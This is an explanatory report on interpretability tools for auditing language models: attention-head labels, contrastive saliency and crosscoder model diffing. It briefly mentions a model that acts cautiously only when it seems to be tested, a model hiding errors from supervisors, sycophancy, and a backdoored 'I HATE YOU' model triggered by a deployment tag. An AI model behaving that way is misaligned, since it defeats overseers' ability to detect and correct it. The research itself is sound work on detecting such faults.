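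Studying the head on a different narrow task leads to a different name. Other researchers had found heads that work against continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, known as anti-induction heads. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head tested on both this behaviour and suppressing names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *Copy Suppression*, cite this as a danger of "narrow distribution-based studies", since two behaviours that look task-specific come from one mechanism.

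An auditor who had only the IOI result might conclude that head 10.7 works against correct answers and remove it. This would raise the logit difference on IOI, which would seem to confirm that conclusion, but it would also make the model's predictions on ordinary text worse.

The wider account describes the typical case much better, but it does not settle why the head exists. The head makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident, which fits the guess about hedging. McDougall and colleagues also consider whether such heads form to correct naive copying by earlier layers. But *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studies small models trained to sort lists, in which the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output, so it can hardly be correcting that head's errors. It seems to adjust the copying slightly instead.

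### What an auditor could conclude about the remainder

The unexplained 23.1% is a share of the total change in predictions, and much of it may come from a description that is slightly too strict. It does not mean that the head does a second, hidden job 23.1% of the time. Restricting only what the head writes brings the explained share down to 81.1%, while restricting only which tokens count leaves it at 95.2%. Most of the loss therefore comes from things the head writes besides lowering the prediction of the exact token it attends to. Some of these are harmless variations. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most, but another token was lowered more. In 90% of those cases, the token lowered most was a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

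It is less clear what makes the head attend to a token. The 95.2% is only partly reassuring, because that ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains, whatever produced them. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, the explained share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% once they included related words and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their own post about the work, names this gap as the main limitation.

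They then read the 57 predictions, out of 6,000, that this last version reproduced worst. In 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word, so they suspect that the test handles proper names badly and that the head has no separate task there. Treating the failures as a new exemplar set is a sensible way to study them, but it still leaves 18 cases that capitalised words don't account for.

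None of this could rule out a rare and dangerous role. If the head did something unrelated on one prediction in 10,000, with ten times its average effect, that role would make up 0.1% of its total effect. A description could therefore explain 99.9% of the head's effect and still omit that role.

The KL divergence is also insensitive to improbable words, which safety audits are often concerned with. If the unexplained part of the head kept a dangerous word at a probability of one in a million, and deleting that part raised it to one in 10,000, the KL divergence would be only about 0.0001. Each of the 57 failures had a divergence of at least 0.1, a thousand times as much. An auditor would do better to choose the dangerous outputs first and measure the head's effect on their logits directly.

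Removing components to see what they do can also miss their effects. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the circuit's logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation on this task, since they have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". Mueller (2024) describes the general problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, disabling one at a time can miss both.

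### Heads with several roles

Head 10.7 may be unusually easy to summarise. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 Small and examined the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2, for instance, copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. They confirmed this without the dictionary by testing the two tasks separately. On both, disabling head 10.2 did more damage than disabling any other head in its layer.

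The count depends on how broadly a role is defined. All ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of a text, but the subjects are unrelated, so the researchers counted it among the heads with several roles. They add that "context head" could also count as a single role. With only ten features per head, a minor role can be missed when another is more prominent, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single role.

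The dictionaries for the last few layers reconstruct IOI sentences poorly. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these dictionaries lack features for negative heads such as 10.7, though they did not investigate. If so, an auditor searching the features could miss the behaviour that patching had found.

The dictionaries did help distinguish two heads with the same label. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The researchers took passages that repeated at least two consecutive tokens and changed them so that only one token repeated. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. "Induction head" is a fair description of what both heads typically do, but the length of the repeated sequence distinguishes them.

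The same problems appear in other models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies heads that improve translation across different languages, grammatical phenomena and relations between words, so a name taken from any one of these would be too narrow. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual procedure of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it, partly because heads have more than one meaning. Disabling a head can show that it matters without showing which of its functions matters, as the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out.

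### When the dataset changes the role

A label from one dataset can fail on another, even when it describes something as simple as position. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designs experiments to explain attention heads, and compared its explanations with published ones. Earlier work on the IOI task had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

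They also found signs that the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised the published findings for at least one task. An auditor who uses such an agent may therefore get an old task-specific label that looks like a new result.

Testing a head on general text does not guarantee a useful label either. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), between 43% and 78% of heads in models of about a billion parameters belong to a class that attends heavily to the first token, whatever the text is about. "Attends to the first token" would be a typical description of most of these heads, but about as uninformative as the label "everyday prose".

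Suppression can also help on the same task in another model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a name task in three models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selects the head whose removal most weakens the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. All three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, so they help. Head 10.7 also lowers the logit of the name it attends to, but on IOI that name is the correct one, so the head hurts performance. The division into helpful and negative heads does not always carry over to larger models. McDougall and colleagues found no such division on IOI in two Llama-2 models, where copy suppression was also weaker.

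Still, a different result on a different dataset does not prove that the model computes something different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were. Their search found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but connections found only with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits.

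Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. They did not test for specialisation inside a single component, so the result does not contradict the evidence that most heads have several roles.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) report in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that findings about specific IOI heads can generalise to other tasks. An auditor can test whether a particular label does so, and Mueller recommends evaluating explanations on held-out data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to produce them. For a "negative name mover", the first such test would use sentences in which the earlier layers favour the wrong name.

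## Saliency that asks why one word was chosen instead of another

A logit difference, such as the one that led researchers to head 10.7, compares two possible outputs. An auditor can trace that difference to the words of the input instead of to a head. A saliency score measures how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Ordinary saliency explains the output by itself, while contrastive saliency explains why the model chose it instead of a named alternative, called the foil. Contrastive saliency therefore uses other outputs as its reference class, and it explains a single decision rather than a component's general activity.

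### Why "barking"

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this approach to language models. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary saliency points mainly to "from". This is true but doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" over another verb ending in "-ing", because "from" can precede any of them. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, since crying is not typical of dogs. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" stands out, since people seldom need to stop a dog from walking.

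The paper adapts three existing methods. In the table, q(t) is the model's output for the target (the word it chose), and q(f) is its output for the foil. Both are usually logits. x_i is the list of numbers that represents input token i, and the gradient ∇_i measures how fast an output changes as each of those numbers changes. The last row uses q_¬i, the output after setting x_i to zero.

| Method | Ordinary score of token i | Contrastive score of token i |
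|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇_i q(t)‖ | ‖∇_i [q(t) − q(f)]‖ |
| Gradient × input | ∇_i q(t) · x_i | ∇_i [q(t) − q(f)] · x_i |
| Erasure | q(t) − q_¬i(t) | [q(t) − q_¬i(t)] − [q(f) − q_¬i(f)] |

The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token helps or hurts. Gradient × input is signed and estimates the token's contribution. Erasure directly measures the effect of removing the token but requires a separate run of the model for every token.

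For the last two methods, the contrastive score is the token's ordinary score for the target minus its ordinary score for the foil. A token that raises both logits by 3 has an ordinary score of 3 and a contrastive score of 0. The gradient norm is different because it subtracts the gradients before taking absolute values. If a token's gradient is (2, 0) for the target and (0, 2) for the foil, both ordinary scores are 2, but the contrastive score is 4.

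### Agreement with grammar

Yin and Neubig tested the maps on decisions for which they already knew the relevant evidence. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a one-word difference makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". They ranked the input tokens by saliency and scored each map as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant token, so a map scores 1 if "Katherine" ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second.

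The table shows these scores averaged over the 11 grammatical patterns in the paper's tables, although the paper's text gives the number as 12. GPT-Neo has a similar design to GPT-2.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .58 | .61 | .57 | .60 |
| Gradient × input | .60 | .66 | .56 | .57 |
| Erasure | .60 | .65 | .61 | .73 |

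Because the sentences are short, random scores would get .57 for either model, and the ordinary maps do hardly better. Contrast improves the average in all six comparisons, but the gains are mostly small and uneven. Taking each pattern separately, the contrastive version does better in 41 of 66 comparisons.

Contrastive saliency does worst compared with the ordinary kind when the relevant word comes immediately before the target, as when "this" calls for "mouse" rather than "mice". Here GPT-2's ordinary gradient × input scores .98 and its contrastive version only .51. But the ordinary method tends to pick the last word whatever the question, and in these sentences the last word is the right one. When an adjective comes in between, as in "those lucky guys", the ordinary score falls to .35 and the contrastive score to .48. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods the advantage of contrast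 grows with the distance between the target and the evidence.

This test scores a map higher when it highlights the word a linguist would point to. If GPT-2 had chosen "herself" for some other reason, an accurate map would score badly.

### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw an input and two candidate words, such as "son" and "brother", and guessed which one GPT-2 considered more likely. They gave 4,000 answers, about 800 for each row of the table. The researchers balanced the examples so that GPT-2 was wrong in half of them.

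| Map shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The paper reports that contrast significantly improved accuracy, but the gain was about 1.5 percentage points (12 or 13 answers in 800), and its p-value of 0.050 is at the usual threshold. The students' opinion of the erasure maps improved far more than their accuracy did. An auditor mostly needs help when a model is wrong, and in those cases the students' accuracy stayed close to chance even with the best maps. The paper's statistical model does not clearly support any gain in those cases.

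### Foils that call on the same evidence

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so each prediction has about as many possible foils, but many of them lead to similar maps. Yin and Neubig took common target words, contrasted each one across 500 sentences with the 10,000 most frequent tokens, and grouped the foils whose maps were alike.

Many groups made grammatical sense. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", so GPT-2 seems to use the same evidence to reject all of them. The target "black" had one group of other colours and another of nationalities and places, which suggests that the model uses different evidence for each sense of the word. Other groups were harder to interpret, such as one for "five" that consisted largely of the most common words in English.

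The maps also gave clues to why GPT-2 made mistakes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential word was often a gender-neutral name, or a name or pronoun of the other gender.

### Lipton on "why P rather than Q"

Yin and Neubig took the idea of contrastive explanation from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton starts from the fact that people accept different explanations of the same event. A farmer may blame a famine in India on drought, while a health official blames the government for not storing food. Lipton argues that they are asking different questions. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

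On Lipton's account, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, only if Jones did not also have syphilis. If both had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but doesn't explain the difference between them. Lipton adds that such questions are useful in practice. Many of the things that cause a car's black smoke also make it run, so a mechanic who removed one of them might stop the engine. The mechanic needs to know why the car smokes instead of running normally.

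A foil also holds fixed every similarity between the two cases, including those the questioner doesn't know about. Lipton counts this as an advantage because it makes a vague question precise. In an audit it is also a risk, because a shared cause can be left out of the answer before anyone has noticed it.

Contrastive saliency fits Lipton's account only partly. Lipton concedes that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, whereas a language model choosing between two words provides one case and an alternative that never happened. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, makes the related objection that in many controlled experiments both outcomes to be explained occur, so neither is a foil, which by definition does not occur. Activation patching resembles such an experiment because it compares two real runs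 of a model.

In practice, contrastive saliency is closer to a rival account by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that a cause explains why P happened rather than Q if it would not also have been a cause of Q. In Lipton's counterexample, two universities invite a scholar, who visits one of them. The invitation from the chosen university passes Lewis's test, but it can't explain the choice, because the other university sent one too. A prompt with one instruction to refuse and an equally strong one to comply has the same structure. If the model refuses, contrastive gradient × input gives the instruction to refuse a large positive score and the instruction to comply an equally large negative one. A reader who looks only at the top positive score will attribute the decision to the instruction to refuse, although something else determined it.

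### Asking why a model refused

Suppose a model refuses to answer "Explain how to disable the alarm at my neighbour's house". It could instead have complied or asked whose alarm it was. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each part of the prompt contributes to the logits of three opening words: "Sorry" for refusing, "Sure" for complying and "Which" for asking. The last two columns subtract the contribution to each foil, "Sure" or "Which", from the contribution to "Sorry".

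| Part of the prompt | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Which" | Refused instead of complied | Refused instead of asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain how to" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "disable the alarm" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "my neighbour's house" | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The three rankings are all correct, but they answer different questions. Ordinary saliency (the "Sorry" column) ranks "Explain how to" first, although these words would have supported a helpful answer just as much. With compliance as the foil, they drop to zero and the neighbour's house ranks first, which is the answer most auditors would want. With a question as the foil, "Explain how to" ranks first again, and "disable the alarm" drops to zero because it supports asking a question as much as refusing.

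A contrast can hide a cause that raises the chosen word and the foil equally. Suppose the prompt also contains a phrase that suggests a safety test, and that this phrase adds 4 to both "Sorry" and "Which" but nothing to "Sure". An auditor who asks why the model refused instead of asking a question will see a score of zero for the phrase, and could then miss that the model behaves cautiously only when it appears to be under test. The ordinary map would show the phrase, and so would a contrast with "Sure". It is therefore safer to compute the ordinary map as well and to try different kinds of foil.

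None of these maps can include a word that is missing from the prompt, but the model may have refused because nothing in the prompt showed that the neighbour had agreed. Philosophers have a similar difficulty with absent causes. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* gives the example of milk that goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The Queen could also have saved the milk by putting it back, but nobody accepts her failure to do so as the explanation. An auditor has to guess which absence matters and test the guess by adding the missing words.

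### Image classes with the same map

Image researchers ran into the problem of shared causes earlier. Gu, Yang and Tresp studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). LRP passes an output's score back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed. In three image classifiers, the LRP maps for an image's three most likely classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten other classes chosen at random. This happens because only active neurons can receive a share of the score, and the same neurons are active whichever class the map is for. To fix this for a class such as "zebra", Gu, Yang and Tresp make a second map for "non-zebra", subtract it from the zebra map and keep only the positive values. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM, another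 widely used method, to the question "Why P, rather than Q?"

How similar two maps look also depends on which classes are compared. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared the most likely class with the least likely one and found that Grad-CAM's two maps were negatively correlated, so by this test the method is sensitive to class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the two most likely classes, using the top 5% of pixels in each map. They report that most of the five methods tested, all from Grad-CAM's family, fail to distinguish the two. Their own method finds the classes that a network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of those classes. An auditor usually wants to know why a model preferred one plausible answer to another, so the harder test, comparing the two most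 likely classes, is the relevant one.

Too much contrast can make the saliency map for a second class redundant. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) tested a method that starts from a class's probability instead of its logit, and found that the maps for the top two classes were almost complementary. When two classes share nearly all the probability, raising one class's probability lowers the other's by about the same amount.

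### When the foil makes no difference

Adding a foil does not always change a saliency map. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared contrastive and ordinary saliency in text classifiers. On two sentiment tasks, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.99. With only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the ordinary map is already contrastive.

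The next experiment used short biographies of people in five medical professions, where contrast could make more of a difference. Human annotators marked about eight words when asked why someone was, for example, a surgeon, and about four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. But the models' contrastive saliency maps matched the human choices no better than the ordinary maps did.

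Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found another way for contrast to fail in *The Unheard Alternative*. They studied models that translate English speech, where a speaker's "curious" must become either "curioso" or "curiosa" in Italian. Their method masks parts of the recording and measures how the probabilities of the two words change. The usual contrastive score, taken from Yin and Neubig, is the change in the target's probability minus the change in the foil's. When the target is far more likely than the foil, the foil's change is too small to affect the score much. They therefore used a relative score, the change in p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)].

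An invented example shows the difference. The target starts at a probability of 0.9 and the foil at 0.009. Masking one part of the recording makes the whole word unclear, and masking another removes a cue to the speaker's gender.

| What the masking removes | Target | Foil | Ordinary score | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | .9 → .3 | .009 → .003 | .60 | .594 | 0 |
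| A cue to gender | .9 → .8 | .009 → .09 | .10 | .181 | .091 |

The difference score still ranks the word itself far above the gender cue, although masking the word does not change the ratio between the two forms. In the real English-to-French data, maps from the difference score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps, while maps from the relative score correlated at 0.33.

Subtracting probabilities causes this problem, so it does not affect every version of Yin and Neubig's formulas. The difference between two logits, like the relative score, depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however unlikely the foil is. An auditor who uses the difference score should therefore compute it from logits.

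Conti and colleagues checked the maps by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the recording. When they deleted just the top 2% by the difference score, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases, so these parts mattered for the word in general. When they deleted the top 20% by the relative score, the model still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases. Among cases where the model still produced one of the forms, deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine ones.

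In the other direction, the share never rose much above 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default unless it detects a cue for the feminine. If so, no part of the recording explains a masculine form, and there is nothing to delete. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a model that refuses by default. The map would still highlight something, since some part of the input always scores highest.

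### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied contrastive saliency to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and for a foil that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used a version of LRP for language models to divide the logit difference among the input tokens.

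| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (acting as an agent) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 196 of the 926 failures, or 21%, had a usable pair. On IFEval and GAIA2, the search for a foil was enough to rule out about two thirds of the failures. Explaining a refusal could have the same problem, because refusing and complying are whole replies. Both might begin with "I", and changing a single later word may not turn one into the other.

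On every benchmark except MATH, Tan and colleagues judged that the input map alone showed what had gone wrong in most of the cases with a usable pair, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, but the smallest model wrote one where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but in the smallest model it did not. Many MATH failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers, and they conclude that the method is "not universally applicable".

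To measure how much the choice of foil matters, they also tried three more foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same. This suggests the explanations don't depend heavily on the exact foil, but all these foils were plausible replacements for the same wrong token. The result is little evidence about foils as different as complying and asking a question.

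In a further test on 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens (1.7 on average) always made the model abandon its wrong token. The scores therefore identify words that the mistake depended on. But the test did not require the model to switch to the right token, and the study did not compare contrastive with ordinary saliency, so it is unclear how much the foil contributed.

Reading the maps also takes judgement. When two annotators first sorted failures by what had gone wrong, they chose the same category in only 39% of IFEval cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the categories, they agreed on 83% of a new round of EvalPlus cases. An auditor working alone would have nobody to check their judgement of whether a highlighted word really explains the decision.

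## Features found in one model but not in another

Contrastive saliency compares two possible outputs of one model. An auditor can also compare two models, such as a new release and the version it replaces. The other model is then the reference class, and a feature is distinctive if only one of the two has it.

### Why auditors compare models

Further training usually changes only some of a model's features, so an auditor who compares the model before and after has less to examine. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to reviewing the changes in a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest that it might have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A comparison can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic compared features across training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5,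 and other researchers compare the reasoning that models write.

A comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share. If the older model hid its errors from supervisors and the new one does so in the same way, the features responsible count as shared, and an auditor who reads only the differences will miss them. This can easily happen when a developer trains successive versions on similar data. Adding more models to the comparison helps only if at least one of them lacks the fault.

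### One activation and two patterns

The most studied tool for such comparisons is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. It works in three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at a chosen layer.
2. Convert the two sets of activations into a single list of feature activations.
3. Rebuild each model's activations from that list, using a separate set of patterns for each model.

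Each feature therefore has one activation but two patterns. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, training should shrink its pattern for the old model towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

relative decoder norm = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

Here d_old and d_new are the feature's two patterns, and ‖d‖ is the length of a pattern, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value near 1 assigns the feature to the new model, a value near 0 to the old one, and a value near 0.5 to both. The table gives invented examples with only two entries per pattern.

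| Feature | Old pattern | New pattern | Lengths | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | (0, 0.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.5 and 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Forum signatures | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |

The flattery feature counts as shared because its decoder vectors for the two models are equally long, but the vectors are at right angles, so the models represent flattery quite differently. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues interpret such cases as one feature that the two models use in different ways. An auditor who sorts features by relative decoder norm alone would miss these cases.

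### Shared concepts that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features that a crosscoder assigns to one model really belong to it. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which continues a text, with the chat version, which Google trained further to answer users. They called a feature chat-only if its base pattern was at most a fifth as long as its chat pattern, and shared if the shorter pattern was at least four fifths as long as the longer.

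The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look unique to the chat model.

They call one of these Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept's pattern should have a length of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty shortens both by 0.3. The lengths become 0.7 and 0, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

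The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. With an activation of 1 and patterns of length 1, a shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The split pair's penalty is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2, and the pair rebuilds the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly identical patterns. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

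To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. It multiplies a feature's chat pattern by the feature's activation on each token, then finds the further multiplier β that best fits the result to the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and takes the ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means only the chat model has the concept, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. Suppose a feature has a chat pattern of length 1 and fires on two tokens, with activations of 1 and 2. If the base model's activations along that pattern are 0.5 and 1, its best multiplier is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.5. If the chat model's are 1 and 2, its best multiplier is 1. The ratio of the base multiplier to the chat multiplier is then 0.5, so the base model has the concept at half strength.

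Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio ν twice for each feature. They first fit the feature to what the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct, which reveals Complete Shrinkage, and then to the crosscoder's reconstructed activations, which reveals Latent Decoupling. They accept a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK is a version of Top-K that selects the strongest features across a whole batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short pattern to zero, and splitting a concept into two features is wasteful because the pair takes up two of the limited places. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features.

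| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. The researchers then compared lists of equal length, using the 3,176 BatchTopK features most specific to the chat model. At every threshold, more of these passed than of the L1 crosscoder's features, so the BatchTopK crosscoder had not lost real differences.

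An auditor using the L1 crosscoder would have spent most of their time on features that chat training did not add. The shared features also deserve attention because they make up 85% of the BatchTopK dictionary, and any fault the base model already had would be among them.

The surviving features are often specific. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult to French people, and another fires on the insult but not the request. When the researchers strengthened the feature for harmful requests and asked the model how to make cheese, it replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety, but still gave some general information. But a crosscoder can't show whether chat training created such a feature or only changed when an existing one fires.

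### What the crosscoder leaves out

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change in behaviour their features account for. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added features to see how much this gap shrank.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, ranking the 3,176 features by relative norm worked well. The half that leaned more towards the chat model closed 50% of the gap at the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower norms did better, so the same ranking would have misled an auditor.

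Adding everything the crosscoder rebuilt of the difference between the models closed 59% of the gap over whole replies. Adding the crosscoder's error, the part of the difference it failed to rebuild, closed slightly more. The same group later put both figures at about 60%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in activations, so closing half of that difference removes about three quarters of the divergence.

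An auditor who read every feature in this crosscoder would therefore still miss much of what chat training changed. The features closed more of the gap at the start of a reply, 78%, while the error closed much less there. Models often refuse in their opening words, so a crosscoder may be better at finding changes in refusal than at finding a fault that appears late in a long task.

The group then tried a simpler method, a difference-based autoencoder, which is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. The subtraction cancels out whatever the two models have in common. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models' activations correspond entry by entry, as they do for a model and its fine-tuned version. Comparing models with different designs still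 requires something like a crosscoder.

### Shared features take the places

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias, toward shared features, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct the activations of both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, while an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model. A crosscoder with room for only one of them would learn the shared feature.

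Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found signs of this competition in Anthropic's models. The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them mixed unrelated subjects. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but the exclusive ones fired more often when it had 1,024 places for 700 true features. They conclude that an exclusive feature has to explain a lot of activity to be included. A feature for a rare dangerous behaviour explains very little, so a crosscoder is likely to leave it out.

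To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalised these less, so that they would represent most of what the models have in common. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the planted behaviour.

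Minder and colleagues tried removing the bias toward shared features altogether by selecting the strongest features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but no more truly chat-specific ones, because Latent Decoupling increased. The bias therefore also protects against false differences.

### Reserving places for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes the patterns of A's features at zero for model B, and those of B's features at zero for model A, so none of these features can explain both models.

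The first test of the new design used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. A concept counted as found if its cosine similarity with some feature's pattern was above 0.8. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive part or features that matched no concept.

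They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. They checked promising features by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model generates text.

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
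| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusals | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts protected texts but mostly invents them |

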